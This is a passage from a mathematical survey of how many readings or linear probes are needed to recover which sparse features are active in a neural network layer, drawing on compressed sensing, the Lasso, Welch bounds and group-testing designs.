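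### The Lasso threshold

Basis pursuit requires the code to reproduce the readings exactly, which makes no sense when the readings contain noise. The Lasso relaxes this requirement. It picks the code that minimises

(1/2p)‖y − Mz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|),

where λ sets how strongly the method favours small values. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proves that when M has independent standard Gaussian entries, the Lasso finds the exact support with high probability if p is slightly above

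2k ln(m − k) + k + 1,

and fails with high probability if p is slightly below it. In the running example the threshold is about 2,860 readings, or 70% of the layer's width, compared with 1,325 for basis pursuit without noise.

The formula follows from a side effect of the penalty.

1. The penalty pulls every active value towards zero by roughly λ, so the fit leaves part of each active feature's contribution in the residual.
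2. An inactive feature's column overlaps with this residual by chance. The overlap is roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation λ√(k/(p − k − 1)).
3. The largest of the m − k overlaps is about √(2 ln(m − k)) times the standard deviation.
4. An inactive feature stays out of the answer only if its overlap is below λ. Requiring this of the largest overlap cancels λ and leaves the threshold.

The noise level cancels too, so cleaner readings do not lower the Lasso's threshold. Noise instead affects how large the smallest active value, z_min, must be. The penalty λ must be large compared with σ√(ln(m − k)/p), or noise alone will add inactive features to the answer, and z_min must be large compared with λ. At the threshold, σ√(ln(m − k)/p) is about 0.07σ, so z_min must be well above 7% of the noise in one reading.

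Wainwright checked the threshold with simulations of 128, 256 and 512 features, running 200 trials per setting. The success rate rose from zero near the predicted count, and more steeply for the larger problems. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) extends the threshold to matrices with mostly zero entries, where each probe responds to only some of the features. But Wang and colleagues show that the required count rises sharply for every decoder once probes respond, on average, to far less than one active feature each. In the running example, this happens when each probe responds to far fewer than one feature in a hundred.

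With Gaussian probes, a fixed dictionary again breaks the independence assumption, because the correlation between two columns of M equals the inner product of the two feature directions. Wainwright's theorem allows correlated columns, but it roughly requires the absolute values of each inactive feature's overlaps with the active features to sum to less than 1. Random directions at d = 4,096 already violate this condition, since 100 overlaps with an average absolute value of about 1/80 add up to 1.25. Like the noiseless 1,325, 2,860 is therefore only a plausible estimate for a trained dictionary.

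A one-pass decoder needs more readings, but the number grows the same way with m and k. Fletcher and colleagues prove that, when all active values are equal, keeping the k largest inner products succeeds once p exceeds about 8k ln(m − k)(1 + 1/SNR), where SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in a reading. At r = 1 this gives about 11,200 readings. Removing the noise lowers it only to 11,050, because most of the error comes from the other active features.

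### All or nothing

One might expect the readings to reveal the support gradually, with half the readings giving half the features. Reeves and colleagues prove that this need not happen. In their setting every active feature has the value 1, k is well below √m, and the signal is strong compared with the noise. The critical count is

p* = 2k ln(m/k) / ln(1 + k/σ²).

Exhaustive search recovers almost all of the support when the number of readings is slightly above p*, but no decoder can recover even a small fixed fraction of it when the number is slightly below. With σ = 1, the formula gives about 400 readings for the running example.

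A reading carries the most information, ½ ln(1 + k/σ²), when the decoder can infer nothing from earlier readings about which features are active. If it can already infer some of the active features, it can predict part of the next reading, so that reading adds less. Identifying all the active features takes about k ln(m/k) nats, which is exactly p* times the maximum per reading. So if recovery is nearly complete at p* readings, every earlier reading must have carried the maximum, and the decoder could have inferred almost nothing about the active features until just before p*.

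The figure of 400 is a limiting value. The explicit form of the theorem is not useful for a layer this size, because its error terms become small enough to use only when m/k exceeds about 10¹⁶⁵ and k/σ² exceeds about nine million. Exhaustive search is also infeasible here, and in 2019 Reeves and colleagues described finding a fast algorithm that works near p* as largely an open problem. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) lists other sparse problems with the same jump, including group testing, where each test shows only whether a group contains at least one positive item. *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA* (2020) cites evidence that a fast algorithm called approximate message passing has its own jump in the linear model.

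Partial recovery is possible when the active features differ in strength. Suppose one active feature has the value 10, the other 99 have the value 1, and σ = 1. After about 100 readings, the strong feature's inner product usually exceeds that of every inactive feature, but finding the other 99 takes many more readings. I expect real networks to be closer to this case than to the equal-strength one, since nothing forces features to have equal values.

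Partial recovery is also possible when k is a fixed fraction of m. Reeves and colleagues note that the error can still jump in this regime, but from one partial level to another. In the same regime, Reeves and Gastpar prove that exact recovery is impossible at a fixed noise level and a fixed number of readings per feature, while recovery with any chosen fraction of errors is possible with enough readings. The number of readings needed for a low error rate depends mainly on the weakest active features. For example, if the 100 active values follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the weakest is typically about 0.0125σ, and the rule p > 2 ln m/r² gives roughly 180,000 readings to find them all. If missing the five weakest is acceptable, the smallest value that matters is about 0.063σ, and the same rule gives roughly 7,000. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, but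 most of the readings are clearly needed to find the last five features.

### Noise in the readings and noise in the activation

All these theorems put the noise in the readings. In a network, the more important error is usually the term e in x = Az + e, which is already in the activation before anyone applies a probe. With both kinds of noise, the readings are

y = P(Az + e) + w.

Averaging 100 readings of the same activation by one probe divides the variance of w by 100. It doesn't reduce e, because b·e is the same in every reading. Using many different probes doesn't remove e either, since d independent exact readings already give x, which contains e.

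Using fewer than d probes makes matters worse. Suppose e has variance σₑ² in every direction, w has variance σ² in each reading, and the probes have unit length. With p < d random perpendicular probes, a feature direction keeps only about p/d of its squared length, while the noise in each reading stays at σₑ² + σ². Rescaling the feature to its original length multiplies the noise variance by d/p. For p ≥ d evenly spread probes, only the reading noise changes with p. The noise variance in the estimate of one feature, leaving aside interference, is therefore

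- (d/p)(σₑ² + σ²) when p is below d, and
- σₑ² + (d/p)σ² when p is at least d.

The amplification of activation noise in the first case is called noise folding. With 1,325 readings, which are enough when there is no noise, d/p is about 3.1, so the standard deviation of the noise is 1.8 times what it is when one reads the whole activation.

Fletcher and colleagues' bound limits how weak an active feature can be for exact recovery. If feature directions are random and the activation contains evenly spread Gaussian noise, with no reading noise, the ratio r is z_min/‖e‖, the weakest active value divided by the length of the unexplained part. With 1,325 readings, exact recovery requires r to be at least about 0.15. Reading all 4,096 coordinates lowers this threshold to about 0.083, and more probes cannot lower it further.

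The bound is stricter when the active features' values are more unequal. If all 100 have the same value, it rules out exact recovery only when e accounts for more than about 59% of the activation's squared length. If the weakest has a tenth of the value of the others, that threshold falls to about 1.4%.

For someone who can read all d coordinates, reading noise is little more than numerical rounding, so e is the noise that matters.

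### The unexplained part of an activation

In a network, e can include features missing from the dictionary, weakly active features beyond the k that the decoder looks for, errors in the feature directions, and any structure that is not a sum of directions. Vompa models e as random, with independent, mean-zero coordinates that do not depend on the active features. Under that assumption, the inner product of e with a unit feature direction has a magnitude of only about 1/√d times the length of e, or 1/64 in the running example. Thresholding then recovers the support if z_min exceeds the largest error on an inactive feature plus the largest error on an active one.

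This independence isn't guaranteed in a network. Running the same input through the model again normally produces the same e, so averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce it. If a missing feature tends to occur with a known one, e depends on the code. e may also be concentrated in a few directions. If it lies along the direction of an inactive feature, it can't be distinguished from that feature being active with value ‖e‖, which is 64 times the typical error under the independent model.

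Some compressed sensing guarantees drop the assumption that the noise is random and allow any e up to a given length. This requires a much stronger signal. Suppose two codes differ only in that one includes the weakest feature, with value z_min, and the other doesn't. Errors of length z_min/2 in opposite directions can then give both codes the same activation. Exact recovery against arbitrary errors therefore requires z_min to be more than 2‖e‖, about 24 times the 0.083‖e‖ that independent Gaussian noise requires at full width. Reeves and Gastpar call guarantees against adversarial noise loose in general, which is fair when the noise is random. For activations, the requirement could lie anywhere between the two figures, depending on how e lines up with the feature directions.

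## What does it cost to read each feature with its own linear probe?

A joint decoder can determine each active feature's contribution to the readings and subtract it. A dedicated probe is used to detect its feature from a single number, so the other features' contributions to that number act as noise, even when the probe uses all d coordinates of the activation.

If b_i is the probe for feature i, its reading is

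b_i·x = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j) + b_i·e.

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference, and the last term comes from the unexplained part of the activation. Doubling the length of the probe doubles all three, so only their ratios matter. The usual convention scales each probe so that b_i·a_i = 1, which makes the reading equal to the feature's own value plus interference plus error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that without this convention, interference can look small just because the probes are short. In its example, three directions lie at 120 degrees, and the probes are shrunk until none responds to another feature by more than 1/20. Rescaling the probes brings the largest response back to 1/2.

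The simplest probe for a feature is the feature's own direction, at unit length. The inner product of two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, or 1/64 in the running example. If k active features all have the value 1, the variances of their contributions add, and the interference has standard deviation √(k/d) = √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.156. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the same order and notes that it controls one decision. Reading every feature in the example requires a million decisions per token.

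### False alarms in the running example

Suppose every active feature has the value 1, e is zero, and each probe classifies its feature as active when its reading exceeds 1/2. The reading for an inactive feature is pure interference, which is close to Gaussian, and the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. An inactive feature therefore has a 0.069% chance of crossing it. With 999,900 inactive features, the probes wrongly classify about 690 as active on each token, when only 100 features are active. They miss an active feature about once every 15 tokens.

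Someone who cares about only one feature has the same problem. If all features are equally common, that feature is active on one token in 10,000, while its probe gives a false alarm on about seven in 10,000, so about seven out of eight alarms are false.

Inactive features outnumber active ones by 10,000 to one, so a higher threshold prevents far more false alarms than it adds misses. A threshold of 0.725 gives about two false alarms and four misses per token. No threshold classifies every feature correctly for a typical token, because the largest inactive reading is about 0.76 and the smallest active reading is about 0.61.

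This remedy depends on all the active values being equal. The interference on an inactive feature has standard deviation ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation. Limiting false alarms to one per token requires a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations. A feature then has an even chance of detection only if it accounts for 4.75²/4,096, or about 0.55%, of the activation's squared length. A hundred equal features have 1% each, which is enough. But if one of them has the value 10 instead of 1, the squared length rises from 100 to 199 and each of the others falls to 0.50%, which is too little. With the threshold back at 1/2, the strong feature raises the number of false alarms from 690 to about 11,700. Matching pursuit would find the strong feature first and subtract it, which a dedicated probe cannot do.

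The unexplained part e has a similar effect. If it makes up a fifth of the squared length and has no particular alignment with the features, the count at threshold 1/2 is about 2,100.

### Better probe vectors for a given dictionary

A probe does not have to point along its feature's direction, so one might hope to choose b_i to avoid the other features. Borobia and colleagues work out the best choice in the mean-square sense. They minimise Σ_{j≠i} (b·a_j)² over all b with b·a_i = 1, and the solution is

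b_i = (AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i / h_i, where h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i.

The leverage of feature i, written h_i, lies between 0 and 1 and is high when few other features use its directions. The smallest achievable sum of squared responses to the other features is 1/h_i − 1, so a feature with leverage 1 can be read without interference. But the leverages always add up to d. With m = 1,000,000 features and d = 4,096, the average leverage is 0.0041, and the average of 1/h_i is at least m/d ≈ 244.

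This gives a floor that no combination of dictionary and probes can beat. Averaged over all pairs, the squared response of a probe to another feature is at least the square of the Welch bound,

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

To prove this floor, let C = BᵀA be the m × m matrix of responses b_i·a_j, whose diagonal entries are all 1. Because the activation has d dimensions, C has rank at most d. For any square matrix, the square of the trace is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. The trace of C is m, so its squared entries sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, so the squared off-diagonal entries sum to at least m²/d − m.

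If each feature in the running example equals 1 with probability 1/10,000, independently of the rest, the floor implies that the root mean square interference over features is at least 0.156. Random feature directions used as their own probes already achieve this, so better probe vectors help only when some features in the dictionary are more crowded than others.

### A width that works for every set of active features

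Garg and colleagues define linear accessibility as a uniform guarantee. A dictionary and a set of probes achieve it with tolerance ε if

|b_i·x − z_i| < ε

for every feature i and every code with at most k nonzero values between −1 and 1. They ask for the smallest width d at which any dictionary and probes can do this. If ε is at most 1/2 and active features have the value 1, a threshold at 1/2 then identifies every support without error.

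Their upper bound comes from a random construction. Fill A with entries that are +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and use each feature's direction as its own probe. The inner product of two directions is then an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so all of them stay below μ with probability at least 1 − δ once

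d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

At most k features interfere with any reading, each by less than μ, so the total interference stays below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k gives

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

which is of order k² log m. The square appears because each overlap must be below ε/k, and the width needed to keep random overlaps that small grows with the inverse square of the overlap.

With ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, a million features require d = 258k². A width of 4,096 is enough for k = 3 but slightly too small for k = 4. At k = 100, the formula gives 2.6 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

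The same formula shows why Garg and colleagues can also conclude that a layer may store exponentially many features. The tighter limit is on k, the number of features active at once. At width 4,096, the formula permits about 200 billion features when k = 3, but about 890,000 when k = 4.

### Why the square of k is nearly unavoidable

A better design might conceivably avoid the square, especially since probes can differ from feature directions. Garg and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound on the width of order

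(k²/log k) · log(m/k).

The proof uses the response matrix C rather than the overlaps between feature directions. Showing that a large set of directions must contain many that overlap isn't enough when probes and directions are separate, because feature directions can overlap heavily as long as each probe is nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features.

1. **What the guarantee forbids.** If feature i alone is active with value 1, its probe must return nearly 1, so each diagonal entry of C is above 1 − ε. Now suppose row i has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign, by the pigeonhole principle. Activating those k features, without feature i, pushes its reading past ε when it should be near zero. So no row can have 2k such entries.
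2. **Low rank forces a large entry.** The identity matrix has full rank, and a matrix close to it cannot have very low rank. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η has rank at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)), provided η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. With η about ε/k, this is of order k² log n / log k. If d is smaller, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k.
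3. **Every large group contains such a pair.** Step 2 also applies to the part of C that belongs to any group of r = m/(4k + 1) features, because a submatrix has no higher rank than the whole. So every group of r features contains two that interfere by more than ε/k.
4. **Interfering pairs are numerous.** Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between any two that interfere by more than ε/k. No r points are free of lines among themselves. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how few lines such a graph can have, gives at least m²/(2r) − m/2 of them.
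5. **The contradiction.** Each line accounts for at least one large entry of C. Dividing by the m rows, some row has at least m/(2r) − 1/2 large entries. With r = m/(4k + 1), that is exactly 2k, which step 1 forbids.

In the running example, step 3 uses groups of about 2,500 features. If the width were below the bound, every group would contain a pair of features that interfere.

The theorem has an unspecified constant and requires the number of features, m, to exceed 5k³/ε². For k = 100 and ε = 1/2, that means more than 20 million features, so the theorem doesn't cover the example. With a million features and the same ε, the condition holds up to k = 36.

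The rank inequality behind the floor of Borobia and colleagues shows that, in the example, thresholded probes cannot identify every set of up to 100 features with value 1. Suppose they could. For any probe, the 100 largest positive responses to other features must sum to less than 1, or those features together would produce as large a response as the probe's own feature does alone. All its remaining positive responses are therefore below 1/100. Likewise, the 99 largest negative responses must not cancel the feature's own contribution, so the remaining ones are smaller than 1/99 in magnitude. The squared responses of one probe to all other features then sum to at most 1 + 10⁶/99², about 103. But at width 4,096 this sum must average at least 243 across probes, so no choice of directions and probes works. For k = 100 the width has to be at least about 9,600, and at width 4,096 no uniform guarantee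 is possible for k above about 65.

### Biases and activation functions

A neuron in a network computes σ(b·x + c), where c is a bias and σ is an activation function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Garg and colleagues show that the bound still applies to such neurons. If σ is increasing, σ(b·x + c) is positive exactly when b·x is above some fixed cutoff, so the neuron makes the same decision as a linear probe with a threshold.

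They then extend the lower bound, with nearly the same argument, to thresholded probes for features with values 0 and 1. If 2k features interfere with a probe by more than 1/(k − 1) each, then either k of them have positive interference and together can make the probe's feature appear active when it is not, or k − 1 of them have negative interference and together can cancel its signal when it is active. No threshold avoids the error in either case. The bound applies to any decoder that gives each feature one weight vector, one bias and one increasing function. Vompa points out that this includes the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues caution that the bound does not cover decoders with further nonlinear computation.

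The ReLU does, however, help estimate feature values on average. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example. Two features share one dimension, along the directions +1 and −1, so the activation is x = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

The best linear estimate of z₁ is p + x/2. It explains half the variance of z₁ for any p, because half the variation in x comes from the other feature. When only feature 2 is active, the estimate of z₁ is about −1/2 instead of 0, and this error persists as features become rarer.

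The ReLU estimates are max(x, 0) for feature 1 and max(−x, 0) for feature 2. They are exact unless both features are active, in which case x is 0 and so are both estimates. This happens with probability p², and the estimates explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. At p = 0.01 that is 99%, compared with 50% for the linear estimate.

A threshold at zero on x itself detects feature 1 on exactly the same inputs as the ReLU does, so the ReLU does not contradict the lower bound. The ReLU improves the values by removing interference from absent features.

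The difference is much larger in the running example. If features are uncorrelated and equally variable, a result in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that linear decoders explain at most a fraction d/m of the total variance, which is 0.41% here. Together, the small errors on a million inactive features far outweigh the hundred active values. Subtracting 1/2 from each reading, applying a ReLU and doubling the result removes nearly all of these errors. With random directions and unit values, this raises the explained share to about 80%. So a low score for a linear estimate is weak evidence that a layer does not store a feature.

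### A probe can be almost perpendicular to its own feature

The lower bound had to allow for probes that differ from feature directions, and Garg and colleagues show how different the two can be. Take two features in four dimensions, with directions

a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0),

and probes

b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3).

Then b₁·a₁ = 1 and b₁·a₂ = 0, and likewise b₂·a₂ = 1 and b₂·a₁ = 0, so both probes read their features perfectly. But the cosine of the angle between b₁ and a₁ is only 1/10, so the probe is 84 degrees away from the feature it detects. The two feature directions are only 26 degrees apart, and so are the two probes.

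Suppose we add one large shared component to all the feature directions and a different, perpendicular one to all the probes. These components largely determine every angle but contribute nothing to the readings. Garg and colleagues do this with m features in superposition. They start from nearly perpendicular directions c_i and set a_i = c_i + λa\* and b_i = c_i + λb\*, where a\* and b\* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the c_i. Increasing λ brings the angle between probe and feature arbitrarily close to 90 degrees. The width is still of order k² log m, but the constant in their proof grows with (1 + λ)⁴, a factor of 256 for λ = 3.

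For a feature to be readable, its direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes. The angles among feature directions, or between a feature and its own probe, do not determine whether it is readable. Garg and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders, where each learned feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The two often differ, and people have disagreed over which is the true direction. In their framework, the encoder vector is a probe and the decoder vector is a feature direction, so they need not coincide.

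Neuroscientists make the same distinction when they train linear classifiers on brain scans. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains that the classifier's weights reflect correlations in the data and do not directly show the source of the activity. It converts the weights w into a forward pattern a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example above, if the two features vary independently with variance 1, the covariance of the activations is a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, and multiplying it by b₁ gives a₁.

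Such arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if no probe or feature direction is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, γ² = 10 and ε = 0, so this bound is exactly 1/10. With unit-length vectors and a small tolerance, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its feature.

Long shared components also make readings more sensitive to errors in the probes. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) assumes that a model's decoding departs slightly from the ideal and shows that the resulting error is largest when the active features have highly correlated directions. If a probe is off by a small vector u, its reading of an activation x changes by u·x, which is at most ‖u‖ times ‖x‖. A hundred perpendicular unit directions add up to an activation of length 10. Adding a shared component with λ = 3 to each direction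 increases that length to about 300, so the same probe error can change the reading by about 30 times as much.

### Guarantees for one set of active features

Each feature's direction serves as its own probe. For one fixed set of active features and random directions, Vompa needs a width of order only k log m. The derivation is similar to that of the uniform upper bound, but it treats the interference as a whole instead of bounding each overlap.

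1. The overlap U of two random unit vectors satisfies E[exp(λU)] ≤ exp(λ²/2d) for every λ. In this respect it behaves like a Gaussian with variance 1/d.
2. The overlaps with different active features are independent, so their exponential moments multiply. For k active features with values between −1 and 1, the interference behaves like a Gaussian with variance at most k/d. It exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k).
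3. Adding this probability over all m features gives a total of at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the interference grows with the square root of k. The required width grows with the square of that factor, so it is proportional to k.

With ε = 1/2, δ = 0.01 and a million features, the condition becomes d ≥ 153k. A layer of width 4,096 therefore allows 26 active features, compared with 3 under the uniform construction. Having k = 100 active features requires about 15,300 dimensions, nearly four times the layer's width, which is consistent with the many false alarms at threshold 1/2.

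The bound is close to the true limit. If the interference were exactly Gaussian, the limit for unit values would be about 32 instead of 26. Vompa tested a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate with 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings, using up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. The estimate converged to the observed rate as failures became rare. The running example is much larger than any tested setting, but a Gaussian approximation should improve as d grows.

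A weaker form of Vompa's result applies to a fixed dictionary with varying inputs if the dictionary looks random. Suppose the chance of failure is at most 1% when both the directions and the active set are random. Then at most 10% of dictionaries can fail on more than 10% of active sets, since otherwise the overall failure rate would exceed 1%.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat a fixed dictionary directly. Each feature has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0, independently of the others. The decoder applies a ReLU to each reading after subtracting half the squared length of the feature direction and the average interference. The proof bounds the remaining interference with Bernstein's inequality, which uses both its variance and the size of its largest possible term. For a unit-length dictionary that covers the space evenly, the decoder finds the exact support with probability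 at least 1 − δ if the expected number of active features, pm, is at most

d · (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6),

where μ is the coherence. When μ is small enough, this is of order d/log m, in line with Vompa's bound.

In the running example, μ is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. With δ = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 0.0065, but random directions have a coherence of about 0.11, which makes the second term 0.018. For a dictionary that met the Welch bound, with μ = 0.0156, the theorem would give a guarantee for 16 active features on average.

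Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact worst-case criterion for probes that equal their feature directions. For each feature, the criterion adds the k largest positive overlaps with other features to the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones. Suitable thresholds exist for every set of up to k active features if and only if this sum is less than the feature's squared length for every feature. The positive overlaps determine the highest reading a probe can return when its feature is absent, and the negative overlaps determine the lowest reading when it is present. Unlike restricted isometry, this criterion can be checked on a given dictionary by computing and sorting its inner products.

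If all overlaps have the same absolute value μ and both signs are common enough, the criterion reduces to the coherence check, (2k − 1)μ < 1. At the Welch bound, this check gives a limit of 32 active features, twice the 16 from the random-support theorem for the same dictionary. Random supports are no harder than worst-case ones, so the theorem's lower limit reflects the constants in its proof. At much larger widths, the theorem would give the higher limit, since d/log m grows faster than √d. For a million random directions, the criterion allows about 6 active features.

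| Dedicated probes, m = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096 | Active features allowed |
|---|---|
| Every set, random directions, tolerance 1/2 (Garg and colleagues) | 3 |
| Every set, random directions, values 0 or 1, estimate from the exact criterion (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | 6 |
| Every set, directions at the Welch bound, values 0 or 1 (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | 32 |
| Every set, any directions and probes, values 0 or 1 | at most about 65 |
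| One given set, random directions, tolerance 1/2, 99% success (Vompa) | 26 |
| One given set, random directions, values 0 or 1, Gaussian estimate for threshold 1/2 | 32 |

The corresponding estimates for basis pursuit were about 370 for nearly every set and 150 for every set.

### How one dictionary can meet one guarantee and fail the other

The linear and the quadratic law can both hold for the same layer. In the running example's random dictionary with k = 26, where Vompa's guarantee applies, a typical set of 26 active features produces interference with a standard deviation of 0.08 on an inactive feature, so a threshold at 1/2 is safe. But suppose the active features are instead the 26, out of a million, whose directions overlap most with the inactive feature's probe. Their overlaps average about 0.067, all with the same sign, and together they produce interference of 1.7. This is well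 above the threshold, so the absent feature is read as active.

Every feature has a set like this, so the uniform guarantee fails for all of them. But it is one set among roughly 10¹²⁹, so a random draw is extremely unlikely to select it. Typical interference grows as √(k/d), while the worst interference grows as k/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping typical interference below a constant therefore requires a width d proportional to k, while keeping the worst interference below it requires a width proportional to k².

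Whether the bad sets matter depends on where the inputs come from. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can craft inputs that combine features in ways natural data never does. In the running example, an attacker would need only about eight well-chosen active features to push a typical probe past 1/2, while a random set of 100 does so less than once in a thousand tries.

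## How many yes-or-no readings are needed?

A probe with a threshold keeps only one bit of its reading. One-bit compressed sensing studies how many such bits a joint decoder needs to identify the support. In its basic form, the decoder receives only the signs of the readings,

y = sign(Mz), with M = PA as before.

The codes z and 2z give the same signs for any probes, so no number of signs can show whether a token's features are all weak or all strong. Finding the support doesn't require this scale, unless "active" means "above some minimum value". *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2016) recovers the scale too by comparing each reading with its own random threshold τ, which gives sign(b·x − τ). Probes that report "present" or "absent" have this form.

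*Improved Bounds for Universal One-Bit Compressive Sensing* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and Kamath, 2017) treats a reading of exactly zero as a third outcome. Two yes-or-no readings, one from b and one from −b, give the same information as one three-outcome reading, so this convention changes the number of readings needed by at most a factor of two.

### The counting bound

A set of p yes-or-no readings has 2ᵖ possible sets of answers. The running example has about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ possible supports, so with fewer than about 1,468 readings, at least two supports must produce the same answers. This minimum is about seven times the 200 exact readings that determine every code.

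Accepting occasional failure hardly lowers the number of readings needed. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) show in *Group Testing* that p readings identify a random support with probability at most 2ᵖ divided by the number of possible supports. With ten readings too few, this probability is at most one in a thousand. The bound holds even if each reading may depend on the earlier answers.

Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026) point out in *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* that the bound also holds for any kind of yes-or-no question. They add that it is easy to reach when any question is allowed, by numbering all the supports in binary and asking for each digit in turn. A linear probe with a threshold can't compute arbitrary digits of a support's number, so the number of readings needed depends on which questions such probes can implement.

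### Testing features in groups

In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed screening soldiers for syphilis by mixing their blood samples and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. His proposal founded the theory of group testing, where a test is positive if its group contains at least one "defective" item. For nonnegative feature values, a probe with a threshold just above zero would perform such a test if it responded equally to every feature in the group and not at all to the others.

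The following nine tests cover twelve features, named A to L. Each feature is in three tests, and no two features share more than one test.

| Test | Features in the test | Result when A and E are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, G, J | positive |
| 2 | A, E, H, K | positive |
| 3 | A, F, I, L | positive |
| 4 | B, D, I, K | negative |
| 5 | B, E, G, L | positive |
| 6 | B, F, H, J | negative |
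| 7 | C, D, H, L | negative |
| 8 | C, E, I, J | positive |
| 9 | C, F, G, K | negative |

The decoder removes every feature that appears in a negative test. Test 4 removes B, D, I and K, test 6 removes F, H and J, test 7 removes C and L, and test 9 removes G, leaving only A and E.

This works for every pair of active features. Two active features can turn at most two of an absent feature's three tests positive, so at least one of its tests is negative and the decoder rules it out. In general, the decoder needs a union-free family, meaning that no feature's set of tests lies inside the union of the sets for k others. The table is union-free for k = 2 but not for k = 3. If D, E and F are active, all nine tests are positive and the decoder reports all twelve features.

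An algebraic design by William Kautz and Richard Singleton scales this up to 9.4 million features by assigning each one its own quadratic polynomial with coefficients modulo the prime 211. For each point u from 0 to 200 and each value v from 0 to 210, one test contains the features whose polynomial has the value v at u. This makes 201 × 211 = 42,411 tests, and each feature is in 201 of them. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so 100 active features appear in at most 200 of an absent feature's tests. At least one of its tests therefore contains no active feature, and the "no" reading on that test shows that the feature is absent.

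No design can do very much better under a uniform guarantee. Aldridge and colleagues quote a lower bound of about 0.864(k + 1)² tests for this kind of family, or 8,800 in the example. They also report that, under a per-input guarantee, random designs reach the counting bound as problems grow large, as long as k grows no faster than about m^0.409. The example has k = m^(1/3), so the limiting count is 1,468.

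The uniform guarantee needs so many tests only because they are all fixed in advance. If each test can depend on earlier results, splitting the features into k groups and repeatedly halving the groups that test positive finds every support with certainty in k log₂(m/k) + O(k) tests, which is again close to the counting bound. Someone who has stored an activation can read it adaptively, provided the probes can perform the tests.

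### Values of both signs

Group testing assumes that active features can't cancel each other. Suppose A has the value 1 and E has the value −1. Test 2 contains both, so its reading is 0. A decoder that takes this as a negative result crosses out both active features. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* calls such a reading an accidental zero.

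Acharya and colleagues avoid this problem with a stronger family and a majority vote. They require any k other features to cover less than half of a feature's tests. The decoder reports a feature if more than half of its tests have nonzero readings. This works for any nonzero values of the active features, because most of an absent feature's tests contain no active feature and read zero, while most of an active feature's tests contain no other active feature that could cancel it.

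The small table fails this stricter condition for k = 2, since two features can cover two thirds of a third feature's tests. For 30 features, 25 tests are enough if each feature is in five tests and any two features share at most one. For the running example, quadratics modulo 401, evaluated at all 401 points, satisfy the condition with 160,801 tests. Each test needs two signs to distinguish zero from nonzero, so this takes about 322,000 yes-or-no readings. Acharya and colleagues show that random families need only on the order of k² log m tests.

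Their lower bound, of order k² log m / log k, applies to any M, including one with negative entries. The proof turns a successful M into a union-free family:

1. Take a feature j and any k − 1 others, and suppose that every reading that responds to j also responds to at least one of the others.
2. Give the others large values, chosen so that their contributions don't cancel in any reading that responds to them. All those readings are then far from zero.
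3. Add feature j with a tiny value. No sign changes, so the readings can't show whether j is active.
4. A successful M must therefore have, for every such choice, a reading that responds to j and to none of the others. The sets of readings that respond to each feature form a union-free family for k − 1, and known limits on the size of such families give the bound.

With the explicit limit that Aldridge and colleagues quote, the running example needs at least about 8,640 readings, more than twice the layer's width.

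For each input, on the order of k log m signs are enough to identify the active features. Gupta, Nowak and Recht (2010) prove this, even for noisy readings, in *Sample complexity for 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse classification*. They give one algorithm that fixes its readings in advance and another that adapts them as it goes. Only the adaptive algorithm is robust to a wide range of feature values.

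### Known values and tolerated errors

The lower bound relies on a feature that is arbitrarily weak compared with the others. This can't happen if all active features have the value 1, and in that case fewer than k² random probes are enough.

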